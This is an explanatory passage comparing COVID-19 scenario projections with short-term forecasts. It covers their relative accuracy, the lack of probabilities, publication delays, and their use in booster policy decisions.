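A hospital that has to hire staff for the winter can't use a forecast that stops after four weeks, so scenario projections are often its only option. Where both exist, the forecast is usually more accurate. Across all rounds, the scenario ensemble's score for cases was 48% worse than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead ensemble. Part of the forecast's advantage was newer data, since a forecast for week 20 could use data up to week 16, while the scenario projection had to rely on data from before week 1. But the comparison also helped the scenarios, because the evaluators chose the closest one after the fact, while a forecaster gets only one attempt.

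Scenarios don't come with probabilities, which users often need. Suppose one scenario projects 40,000 admissions and another projects 90,000. A manager who gives the first a 70% chance and the second 30% should expect 55,000 on average, while one who reverses those chances should expect 75,000. The modellers leave that judgement to readers, who may know less than they do about variants or future policy. A forecaster has to make the judgement and can be scored on it.

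Scenarios also go out of date quickly. The hub took five weeks on average to publish projections after finalising the assumptions, and the organisers cancelled one round because Omicron had made it obsolete before release. The projections did poorly at predicting changes of direction. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, the ensemble's median showed a rise only 24% of the time.

Scenario projections let users compare policies. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance written for US health departments, treats the distinction between forecasts and scenarios as essential to using either. An official can't decide whether to offer a booster from a forecast of 60,000 admissions, but can from two scenarios, one with 60,000 admissions if people get the booster and one with 80,000 if they don't. If the real number is 30,000, both were far too high, but the booster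 may still have prevented a quarter of admissions if the model's error affected both scenarios by the same proportion. Hub projections of this kind informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022.

Howerton and colleagues did not test whether such differences between scenarios were accurate. Testing this would require other evidence, such as a comparison of admissions among people who did and didn't get the booster. The Delta projections scored badly but were still useful, because they correctly predicted a resurgence while cases were low.
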